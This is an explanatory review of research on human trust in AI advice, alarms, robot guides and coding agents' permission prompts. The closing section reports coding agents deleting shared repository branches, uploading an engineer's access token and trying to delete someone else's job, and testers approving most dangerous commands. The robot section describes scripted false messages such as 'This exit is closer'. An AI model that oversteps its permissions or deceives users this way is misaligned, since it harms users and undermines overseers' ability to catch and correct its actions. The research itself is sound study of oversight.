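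When the AI disagreed with students, those least confident in their first answer switched to its answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. This fits the pattern from the milk plant, where operators weighed their trust in the controller against their confidence in themselves.

The second experiment had 100 students in five groups. One group worked alone and got 24.6% of the puzzles right. The other four saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the probability that the AI assigned to each option. The AI was right on six of each group's ten puzzles, and these groups got between 53.5% and 60.5% right.

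The groups seemed to differ more in how they handled the AI's mistakes. Each group had 20 students, and the AI gave each student four wrong answers. Students with written explanations corrected 13 of those 80 answers (16.2%), and students with probabilities corrected 30 (37.5%). But students with explanations also accepted more of the AI's right answers (84.2% against 75.8%), so the overall difference was small, with 57.0% of puzzles correct for explanations and 60.5% for probabilities.

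How often people corrected the AI did not differ significantly across the four kinds of support (p = .055). If all four worked equally well, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 5.5% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The result is suggestive, but it can't establish that explanations make errors harder to catch.

A more serious problem is that the two groups saw different mistakes. Students with explanations saw puzzles that Claude had got wrong, while students with probabilities saw puzzles that DCNet, a network built for this kind of puzzle, had got wrong. If Claude's wrong answers happened to be more tempting, students would have corrected fewer of them regardless of whether they saw explanations or probabilities.

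Cohen and colleagues originally called the paper "The Persuasion Paradox" and wrote in its abstract that "fluent explanations systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". They revised it in August 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), they kept the two percentages but removed the word "persuasion", reported that the difference was not significant, and concluded that no single kind of support always works. SmarterArticles thinks the researchers were correcting an overstatement, which is the most likely reason, since neither the significance test nor the third experiment supported the original title.

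### Why explanations did better with law questions

Written explanations did best in the third experiment, which used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Eighty students answered ten questions each, and the AI again got six right. The table compares the two kinds of support across both tasks. The first figure in each law row and the last figure in the first row are calculated from the published results using the formula above.

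| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, written explanation | 84% | 16% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 76% | 38% | 60.5% |
| Law questions, written explanation | 89% | 48% | 72.5% |
| Law questions, probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47.0% |

On law questions, written explanations helped people accept the AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones, as a display that calibrates trust should. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, compared with 55.5% for those who saw explanations written by human experts. Only students who saw the AI's own explanations did better than the AI alone.

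One possible reason is that readers can check an explanation of a law question. If the explanation is that an argument confuses correlation with cause, they can reread the argument to check. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, which readers must then translate back into shapes.

The experiments also differed in model and prompt. A newer model, ChatGPT-5, answered the law questions, and its explanations may simply have been better. The researchers asked it to comment on all four options, which gave readers a case for each alternative, but asked Claude to explain only its chosen answer. ChatGPT-5 also often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so its probabilities were a poor guide. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the task, the model and the explanations.

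### Reasons in medicine and in judging a competition

 

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses with an AI's help. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points in the 73% of cases where the AI was right, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. By the formula above, the loss would have to exceed 17 points to cancel the gain, because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

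Radiology has a similar trade-off. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America describes an experiment in which doctors got one of two kinds of explanation with an AI's diagnosis. Local explanations pointed to the part of the image that mattered, and global ones showed similar images from earlier cases.

| | Doctors' accuracy, local explanations | Doctors' accuracy, global explanations |
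|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Doctors also decided faster with local explanations. On these figures, local explanations produce more correct diagnoses as long as the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. This comparison counts every error equally, though a missed cancer may matter far more than an unnecessary second scan. Neither kind of explanation protected doctors well against the AI's mistakes. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, about three-quarters of the doctors' diagnoses were wrong too.

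iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that people screening real entries to a social impact competition run by MIT Solve made better decisions when they saw a language model's recommendations without reasons. Adding written reasons made them follow the recommendations more but did not improve their decisions. According to APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, the researchers judged the decisions against those of independent experts. An "error" was therefore a disagreement with experts about which ideas were promising, and screeners had little information that could settle it.

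### Confidence scores

A confidence score is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. If the scores are calibrated, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an AI's advice and found that confidence scores led people to follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Explanations did not immediately change how much people followed it.

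People also respond to confidence scores that mean very little. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. After each answer, participants saw high-, medium- or low-confidence advice from what they thought was an AI, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice so that half of it was right.

In eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. In seven puzzles the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. People often accepted wrong advice labeled high-confidence and rejected right advice labeled low-confidence. The researchers measured how strongly people rejected right advice with an index where 1 means rejecting and accepting it equally often. It was 0.54 when labels were accurate and 6.29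 when they were misleading.

The 20-point gain overstates what a real confidence score can achieve, because in those eight puzzles the label was always high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. Even with a perfectly calibrated score, advice rated at 80% confidence is wrong one time in five. Over the whole experiment, the labels correctly reflected whether the advice was right in only 8 of 15 cases, barely better than chance, but people still acted on them.

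An AI's confidence can also determine which cases a person handles. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers would have been if the AI had answered every visual puzzle in which its top option was more than 10 percentage points more probable than the next, and the students had answered the rest. This division gave the highest accuracy of all. They treat it only as a benchmark, because the calculation reused answers from students who had already seen the probabilities. Dividing the puzzles this way would also leave nobody to catch the AI's confident mistakes.

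### Alarms with more than one level

An ordinary alarm doesn't show how likely it is to be correct. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and two colleagues studied likelihood alarms, which have several levels, such as "caution" for a possible event and "warning" for a probable one.

The designers of the first section's alarm system, which monitored 1,000 situations, had to choose between a low threshold and a high one. A likelihood alarm uses both, giving a caution when the reading passes the lower threshold and a warning when it passes the higher one.

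| Signal | Situations | Real events | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | about 16 | about 6 | 38% |
| Caution | about 92 | about 3 | 3% |
| Silence | 892 | 1 | 0.1% |

Splitting alerts into warnings and cautions lets a busy user answer warnings at once and look into cautions when she has time, though it doesn't make the sensor any better. If she ignores every caution, she misses the same events as she would with only the higher threshold, and the cautions still interrupt her.

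Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, report that people generally trust and depend more on alerts that are more likely to be correct. This does not always lead to better decisions. In a 2017 experiment the paper describes, rings on a simulated sonar display showed how likely each signal was to be a target, but they did not improve people's overall ability to tell targets from noise.

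### Which figure to give people about an alarm

Du and colleagues tested whether it matters which of an alarm's error rates people know. People who know only an alarm's hit rate may overestimate how many of its alerts are true because they overlook how rare the event is, a mistake called base-rate neglect.

Sixty students at the University of Michigan used a joystick to keep simulated drones on course while looking for people in the drones' photos. They could see only one task at a time, and a detector sounded an alert when it found a threat. Each student worked with a less reliable detector and a more reliable one. One group learned how often the detector was right overall, and another learned how often its alerts and its silences were right (its predictive values). The third learned how often it sounded an alert when there was a threat (its hit rate) and how often it stayed silent when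 there was none.

The less reliable detector was right 74% of the time overall. Its alerts were correct 54% of the time, and its silences were correct 92% of the time. It alerted students to 87% of threats and stayed silent in 69% of harmless cases. The table shows how often students relied on the detector's silence, meaning they neither checked the photographs nor reported a threat.

| Figures the students saw | Relied on silence, less reliable detector | Relied on silence, more reliable detector | Total score, less reliable | Total score, more reliable |
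|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 47% | 80% | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Hit rate and correct silences | 38% | 60% | 9.9 | 11.4 |

Students who knew the predictive values relied on the detector the most when it gave no alarm. Both they and the students who knew the overall figure scored higher than the third group. They did so by steering better, since all three groups found threats about equally well. The figures changed what students did, but trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

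Predictive values did not change compliance. Students in all groups checked most alerts from the less reliable detector, perhaps because steering was boring, as some of them said.

Du and colleagues consider it best to rely on a detector's silence as often as that silence is correct, which would be 92% of the time for the less reliable detector. This is probability matching, which is rarely the best strategy. Finding a threat earned at most 5 points, and a threat was present in only 2 of the detector's 26 silences, so checking during silence gained at most about 0.4 points on average. If looking away from the steering task lost students more points than that, they should never have checked during silence.

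The experiment also doesn't prove that students ignored the base rate, because nobody told them what it was. Students shown the hit rate had to estimate from experience that 30% of trials contained a threat. Designers can remove the need for this estimate by giving predictive values directly, but these hold only where the event is as common as it was in the test.

### Two scores for the same applicant

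A score can also be uncertain because another equally accurate model may rate the same person differently, and a user who sees only one score can't detect this. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied whether this uncertainty affects admissions officers at a selective US university.

The researchers built two models that used past decisions to predict an applicant's chance of admission. The models used the same method but slightly different training data, and were about equally accurate. Each rated applicants from 1 to 10, and they gave different ratings to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 cycle. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's rating admissions officers would see.

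When the models disagreed, showing the higher rating raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which model they saw. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 1.1. Only about 4.2% of these applicants were admitted, so a rise of 1.1 points would still improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

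The officers had essays, recommendation letters and other evidence that the models lacked, and the university meant the ratings only to help them decide where to focus. They may have weighed the ratings sensibly against this evidence, or almost entirely ignored them, as Pennsylvania's judges did with their tool. The experiment doesn't show which they did. The officers also didn't see how uncertain each rating was, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have used that information.

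### Overall accuracy and similar past cases

A track record shows how often a system has been right. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of track record with confidence scores in an experiment with 272 people. Participants used facts such as age, education and working hours to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 more for a bonus and learned after each one whether they had been right.

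To show the AI's record on similar cases, the researchers trained a second model on the AI's mistakes. The second model sorted people into groups for which the AI had been more or less accurate. The display might then show the AI's overall accuracy, which was 80%, and its accuracy for people similar to the person in question, such as 82.5%.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
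| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Its answer and confidence | 82.5% |
| Its answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026), which applies these results to medicine, concludes that showing a system's results on similar past cases helped, but stating its overall accuracy did not.

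An overall accuracy figure can't show people which answers to doubt. Participants could also estimate it themselves, because they learned after every case whether they had been right. Seeing the figure made them follow the AI more, but by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. In an earlier experiment that Du and colleagues describe, people likewise rated an aid more favourably when they knew how many errors it had made.

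Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that four of the AI's eight mistakes came with low confidence and a poor record on similar cases. The other four came with high confidence and a good record, so both the confidence score and the track record were misleading. The next table gives the odds of following the AI, relative to people who saw only its answer. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

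| | AI right | AI wrong, display gave a warning | AI wrong, display was reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Confidence | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Confidence scores and the AI's record on similar cases both helped people follow correct answers and reject mistakes that came with a warning, but they also made people more likely to follow mistakes that looked safe. Wang's article describes the record on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The table shows only that the record did less harm than a confidence score in those cases, and the difference was not significant.

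The evidence that showing people similar cases improves their decisions is also thin. People who saw similar cases did 2.5 percentage points better than those who saw only the AI's answer, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −1 to 6 points. The researchers recruited the group without an AI separately, so assignment to it was not random. The participants were members of the public guessing incomes, and doctors may respond differently.

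The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their trust in the AI or their understanding of it. As in the Michigan experiment, people made better use of a system without reporting more trust in it.

### Whether users can check what they see

SmarterArticles describes five experiments in which Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced participants' reliance on wrong advice when they made checking easier than solving the maze unaided. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they stand to gain. This may be why explanations help in some tasks but not in others. Many earlier explanations may have failed because they saved people no work.

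This fits the law questions, where readers could compare a reason with the text, and the sepsis alerts at Johns Hopkins, which showed clinicians which measurements to check. It also explains why a reason can do harm when it is hard to check, since a reader who can't test an argument may judge it by how well it is written.

People can't check a confidence score in the same way, because a single case doesn't show whether 80% was the right figure. They can compare scores with results over many cases if they learn the results. Otherwise, they depend on the developers to make that comparison. No display helps with facts it leaves out. For example, a coding agent's permissions can have limits that the user doesn't see.

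| What users see | Effect on trust or dependence | Effect on decisions | When it is most likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the system may err | Raised both, even when unwarranted | Can lead people to depend on a poor system | Users can recognise the cases in which it errs |
| General workings | No clear increase | No clear gain, and large mistakes were harder to spot | Users have time to study the model and know when a case is unusual |
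| Reasons for one answer | Often made people follow advice more | Helped when the AI was right, often harmed when it was wrong, and helped in both cases with law questions | Users can check the reason against material in front of them |
| Confidence in one answer | Made people follow confident answers more | Helped if confidence matched accuracy, but made confident mistakes more persuasive | Developers have compared the scores with results, or users see enough results to do so |
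| Predictive values of an alarm | More reliance on silence, no clear change in trust | Higher total scores than with hit rates | The event is as common in use as it was in testing |
| Overall accuracy | Made people follow right and wrong advice about equally more | No significant gain | Users are deciding whether to use the system at all |
| Accuracy on similar cases | No clear change in trust, but people followed right answers more | Small and uncertain gain | The past cases resemble the present one, and users can inspect them |

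## Robots that fail and apologise

Confidence scores and track records can warn users before a system makes a mistake. Researchers have also studied, mostly with robots, what a system should do after users have seen it make one. In online experiments, many people stopped following a robot that had guided them badly, and a well-timed apology made them more likely to follow it again. In a real building with smoke in the hallway, people followed a robot that had guided them badly even though it hadn't apologised.

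### A bad guide in a smoke-filled hallway

Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner and their colleagues at Georgia Tech were developing robots to lead people out of burning buildings, and wanted to know whether people would follow one that had already made a mistake. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's article *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot* (2016) describes their experiment. The volunteers, mostly college students, did not know its purpose. Each followed a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. For half of those in the main experiment, a hidden researcher steered the robot into the wrong room, where it circled twice before going on to the conference room.

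The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot lit up in red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left the way they came in, through a doorway marked with exit signs.

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), all 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 whose robot was a bad guide. That group is small, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If only three-quarters of people were willing to follow a bad guide, there would be about a 2% chance of all 13 doing so.

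The team tested other robot failures on another 16 people. In some trials the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. In others it pointed into a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's directions, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit.

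Wagner et al. (2018), in *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon*, consider several explanations for why people followed the robot. Most participants said they had noticed its early mistake, but some thought the smoke was part of the experiment or did not feel in immediate danger. Stress may have made people focus on the most obvious way out, where the robot was pointing, and many never noticed the exit sign. The researchers suggested to the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure.

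If participants did not realise they had a choice, their behaviour is weak evidence that they trusted the robot. When asked, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner et al. suspect that people inferred this from having followed it. Wagner et al. also describe a study in which a robot asked students to let it into a locked dormitory. Of the 15 students who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in.

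Following the robot in the main experiment may have been reasonable, because the robot pointed to a real exit, and one that gets lost on the way to a meeting room may still be able to guide people to an exit. The version with the dark room is better evidence of misuse, but few people took part in it.

### The same mistake on a screen

Online participants reacted quite differently to bad guidance. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of two virtual mazes, with the option of a robot guide in each. Some robots went straight to the exit, while others made a long detour or stopped in the wrong place. In one experiment, people could earn a $1 bonus for getting out quickly. In the other, they had to act as if in an emergency, and the screen told them they would survive only if they got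 out in time.

In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) simulated an office where a robot led people to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour. Then a fire alarm sounded and they had 30 seconds to get out.

| Experiment | Followed the robot after good guidance | Followed it after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Online maze, bonus | 83% | 70% |
| Online maze, emergency | 97% | about 50% |
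| Online office, fire alarm | 71% | 24% |
| Real building, smoke | 100% | 100% |

In the bonus maze, about half of the people with a bad guide lost their trust in it, yet most used it again. At least 15 of the 42 who used it again said they were curious. In the emergency maze, use of the guide fell along with trust.

People who gave up on a bad guide robot in the mazes were right to do so, because it always did as badly the second time. By contrast, the people who abandoned the algorithm in the forecasting experiments gave up better forecasts than their own.

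The hallway and the online office differed in too many ways to isolate one cause of the different results. One likely cause is that the online screen clearly showed a sign to another exit, while few people in the hallway noticed the sign there. The online participants had also just been asked whether the robot had guided them well, which may have kept its mistake in their minds. Designers should be wary of concluding from online studies that people will stop following a robot once it fails.

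### What a system can do after a failure

Researchers mostly study four things that a robot can say after a failure, which differ from repairing the robot itself:

- An apology expresses regret, as in "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here."
- A denial puts the blame somewhere else.
- An explanation gives the reason for the failure, such as a badly adjusted sensor.
- A promise states that the robot will do better.
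- A technical fix changes the robot so that the failure becomes less likely.

According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), researchers expect apologies to encourage forgiveness and explanations to restore trust by informing people.

In 2018, Ewart de Visser, Richard Pak and Tyler Shaw proposed a framework for such messages. They argued that people will come to relate to highly autonomous machines much as they relate to each other, so designers should give machines the human ability to build and repair trust. They defined trust repair as something a system does to raise a person's trust after lowering it. In 2020, de Visser and a larger group added trust dampening, which lowers trust that is too high. The evacuation robot needed dampening, such as a sign warning people that its map was out of date.

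The theory also distinguishes failures of competence, in which someone cannot do a task, from failures of integrity, in which someone breaks a principle that others expect them to keep. Good drivers sometimes have accidents, so one accident is weak evidence of incompetence, whereas a single fraud is strong evidence of dishonesty because honest people rarely cheat. An apology should therefore do more good after a failure of competence, when accepting the blame is less damaging.

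Robinette and colleagues cite an experiment on job candidates who had done something wrong in an earlier job. Taking the blame ("I was unaware of that law") helped somewhat after a failure of competence, while blaming someone else ("My boss pressured me to do it") helped after a failure of integrity.

*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) reports an experiment in which people ran into a hazard and their partner, either a human or a robot, then explained why. When the partner said it had failed to detect the threat, the explanation restored people's belief in its ability, good intentions and integrity, but when it said it had knowingly taken a risky route because it was the fastest, only belief in its ability recovered. The results were the same for human and robot partners. A robot can't be dishonest in quite the way a person can, but people's caution still makes sense, because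 a better sensor won't help if the robot's designers value speed over safety.

Experimental results conflict on whether a robot should accept blame for a failure. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies in which a robot blames itself can do better than denials, and that a denial may be worse than saying nothing. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which explanations that blamed outside factors restored the most trust. Designers could misuse this result, because such an explanation might work just as well when false.

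*Would You Trust Me Now* (2025) found that people who were trusting by nature were more receptive to a robot's apologies. They may already be the most likely to trust a robot too much.

### An apology at the moment of decision

The robot took the detour with most of the 319 people in the online office. It showed some of them a speech bubble in which it apologised or promised to be a better guide, either on reaching the meeting room or later, during the emergency. It told another group during the emergency, "This exit is closer."

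Neither the apology nor the promise made a significant difference on arrival. During the emergency, all three messages led more people to follow the robot, about the same share as followed a robot that had made no mistake. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so the messages probably did more than attract attention.

The evidence that timing matters is firmer for promises than for apologies. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one, but the difference between the late and early apologies could be due to chance (p = .089). Each message group had only 25 to 41 people. Robinette and colleagues also excluded the 29% of participants who couldn't recall the robot's message, so the results apply only to people who remember such messages.

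The researchers suggest that a promise to do better "next time" has little effect because there may be no next time, whereas a promise about "this time" is definite. Fading memory may also contribute. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* describes a later test in which 23% of people followed the robot after an early message and 70% after a late one. When the survey between the mistake and the emergency was apparently shorter, the gap narrowed to 33% against 58%.

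*When Robots Say No* cites what appears to be the original timing result to support explaining a failure while it is happening. But in that study, the messages that worked came later, when people were choosing an exit.

It is doubtful whether these messages repaired trust. The researchers asked participants about their trust but reported only whether participants followed the robot after each message. "This exit is closer" got people to follow the robot without mentioning its mistake, perhaps because it gave people in a hurry a reason to choose that exit. The message was false, because the two exits were about equally far away, but participants did not check. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, likewise found that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot when a simulated crowd was going another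 way.

### When the robot fails again

A robot that apologises and then makes the same mistake gives people a reason to ignore its next apology. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested whether apologies, denials, explanations and promises could repair people's trust in a robot that failed three times. The University of Michigan reports that none of them fully restored trust after the third failure.

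*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than a robot that had said nothing. This reaction is sensible because the second failure also shows that the robot's promises are unreliable.

Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, treat trust repair as an attempt at persuasion, which can work in two ways. The message can give real information about the failure to a person who has the time and motivation to think about it, or it can make an emotional appeal, such as "I'm sorry", that the person accepts at face value. Drawing on persuasion research, they predict that repair based on information lasts and grows stronger with repetition, while repair based on an emotional appeal soon wears off. They also expect busy or distracted people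 to be more open to emotional appeals.

This fits with apologies becoming less effective, but explanations also failed to restore trust fully after three failures. The robot's explanations may have contained too little information, or people may have stopped believing them as the failures continued. Pak and Rovira built their model to explain conflicting results and did not test it with a new experiment.

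Messages meant to repair trust have a small average benefit. Esterwood and Robert pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants that compared a repair message with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood calls the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful" in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025). The effect could be larger in particular situations, such as when the message comes at the moment of decision, but designers have little reason to expect much from a standard apology.

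The milk plant's operators regained most of their trust within a few intervals once the pump worked again, without any apology. But good performance can restore trust only if people keep using the system. Esterwood warns in an article from the University of Michigan's School of Information that people may never give a robot the chance to show that it has improved.

### Chatbots that correct themselves

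Many chatbots apologise whenever a user objects to an answer. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots based on large language models. People generally preferred the explanatory ones, but they disagreed about which kind was appropriate when the chatbot had invented facts. The experiment had no condition without an apology, so it does not show whether apologising helps.

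A correction is more useful than an apology because it gives the user the right information. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared corrections from the chatbot that had made the error, from a web page and from a second, expert chatbot. All three changed people's false beliefs equally well, but the first chatbot kept its credibility only when it corrected itself. In that case, people treated the error as an honest mistake, though some still trusted the chatbot less than before.

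Self-correction is evidence that a chatbot can detect some of its errors, so keeping some trust in it is reasonable. But people may then assume that whatever it doesn't correct is right, much as they assume nothing is wrong when an alarm stays silent. If a chatbot makes 100 statements, 10 of them wrong, and corrects 3 of the errors, 7 of the remaining 97 statements are still wrong. The error rate has fallen only from 10% to about 7%, so a user who takes the corrections as a sign of careful checking will trust the rest too much.

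Robots can also try to fix their mistakes physically. *Oops, I Did It Again* cites a study in which people trusted a robot more if it attempted a repair, even an imperfect one, than if it did nothing.

### Repairing trust without repairing the system

An apology does not fix a faulty map or sensor. If people lost trust because the system is unreliable, restoring that trust makes their judgment of the system less accurate and encourages misuse. The 2018 framework is open to this objection because it defines repair as raising trust, even when the system is unreliable. The 2020 addition of dampening, which means lowering excessive trust, partly meets the objection, but a designer still has to know whether a user's trust is too high or too low.

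Some messages in these experiments did more than apologise. In one that Wagner lists, the robot says, "I had trouble seeing the room, but I fixed my camera." This was untrue, because the robot existed only on a screen and the researchers had programmed the detour. Such a message is acceptable in an experiment if participants later learn the truth, but a company that used it about an unrepaired product would be deceiving its customers.

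The advice to save an apology for the next decision also raises an ethical problem, because people have the least time to check what a robot tells them during an emergency. An apology soon after the mistake seems to change their behaviour less, but it gives them time to consider whether to follow the robot again. *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) treats excessive trust in robots as an ethical problem for emergencies and self-driving cars. After the smoke experiment, Wagner said that a more important question might be "how to prevent them from trusting these robots too much".

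Defenders of trust repair can reply that people often overreact to a single error, and that an apology can bring their trust back to where it should be. Whether someone has overreacted depends on how much she has seen the system do. Suppose she starts with no idea how reliable a robot is, so that every success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard result in probability, then gives her best estimate of its success rate:

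estimated success rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2)

| What the user has seen so far | Estimate before a new failure | Estimate after it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 33% |
| 4 successes in 4 attempts | 83% | 71% |
| 19 successes in 20 attempts | 91% | 87% |

One more failure should barely change an experienced user's estimate of a robot's reliability. If her estimate drops from 91% to 60%, an apology that brings it back to 87% makes her trust more accurate. A newcomer whose first trip with the robot goes wrong has good reason to lower her estimate a lot, and an apology that prevents this makes her trust less accurate. The people in Robinette's online office were newcomers, so the case for repairing their trust was weak, although getting lost on the way to a meeting room may be poor evidence of whether a robot can find the exits.

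The rule assumes that the robot stays the same. After a real fix, old failures predict future ones less well, and truthfully telling people about the fix helps them. Esterwood advises that a robot should master a task before trying to repair trust in its ability to do it. This order answers most of the objection and makes repair useful, since people might otherwise avoid a system that now works.

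Few experiments can show whether a repair message corrects an overreaction to the failure or simply raises trust. Pak and Rovira note that most studies compare different repairs by the level of trust afterwards, without measuring how far trust fell and how much of it returned. *AI apology* (2025), a review of research from 2020 to 2023, calls for more attention to long-term outcomes and to improving the systems themselves.

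In a better test, researchers would repair the robot for half of the participants, leave it faulty for the rest, and have it apologise to half of each group. If the apology made people follow both robots more, it would only have raised trust, but if it made them follow only the repaired robot more, it would have made their trust more accurate. Participants would need to have seen the robot work well before it failed, and to make many decisions after the failure. Researchers should also ask them how often they expect the robot to fail, and compare their answers with its true failure rate.

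## Coding agents and the permission prompts people approve

A coding agent can do lasting damage by deleting the wrong files, so many of these agents ask the user for permission before they act. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. When Anthropic tested 1,053 people, most approved a clearly dangerous command. Since August 2026 Anthropic has been replacing most of the prompts with an automated review.

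### Why a coding agent asks first

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and sending code to other computers. When a developer asks it to fix a failing test, it opens the relevant files, changes a few lines, runs the test, reads the error message and tries again. One request can lead to dozens of commands that the developer did not choose.

Some of these commands go further than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In another example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it might have belonged to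 someone else.

A permission prompt lets the user stop a coding agent's action before it happens. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents in use, Claude Code needed permission to edit files, to read files outside the folder where it started, and to run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The user could allow an action once, refuse it, or tell Claude Code not to ask about that kind of action again.

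### An alarm that is nearly always needless

A permission prompt works like an alarm with a very low threshold. It appears whenever an agent attempts a certain type of action, whether or not anything suggests danger, so renaming a scratch file and erasing a project can both trigger one. Such prompts catch nearly every harmful action, but their positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is tiny.

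Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns a harmful command, and reading a prompt properly takes 10 seconds. A user who reads every prompt properly then spends almost three hours reading for each harmful command she could stop. That is worthwhile if the command would have wiped a customer database, but not if it would have lost her ten minutes of work. Since she doesn't know in advance how much damage the next harmful command would do, she can't easily tell whether careful reading is worth the time.

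Most of the air traffic controllers in West Africa said they still examined alerts that were nearly always false, but they got only about one a day. Claude Code could prompt a developer for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. A controller could also ignore an alert and keep working, whereas an unanswered permission prompt stops the agent, and the quickest way to restart it is to approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an interview and survey study of people who build software, quotes a developer who complained, "Every 10 seconds I have to click something."

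Checking a prompt can also be hard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

Sometimes a command doesn't contain the information the user needs to decide whether to approve it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Sending a report to a colleague is harmless unless the agent copied a password into it five steps earlier. Earlier research found that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed a phone app, even though those screens described a fixed list of permissions.

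### What people approve and what they reject

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the rate alone can't show that, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless and wanted.

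The company's better argument compares permission prompts with plans. Claude Code can also present a plan of the steps it proposes to take, and users reject 39% of these plans, so the same people do read and push back on some of what the agent shows them. However, a user reviewing a plan is judging whether the agent has understood what she wants, which she knows better than anyone. She may also reject a good plan just to improve it, much as people in the forecasting experiments liked to adjust a model's figures, whereas refusing a single command rarely gets her anything better.

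To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

| | Dangerous commands stopped |
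|---|---|
| Testers, all sessions | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Testers, early in a session | about 17% |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% |
| Automated review of the same commands | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

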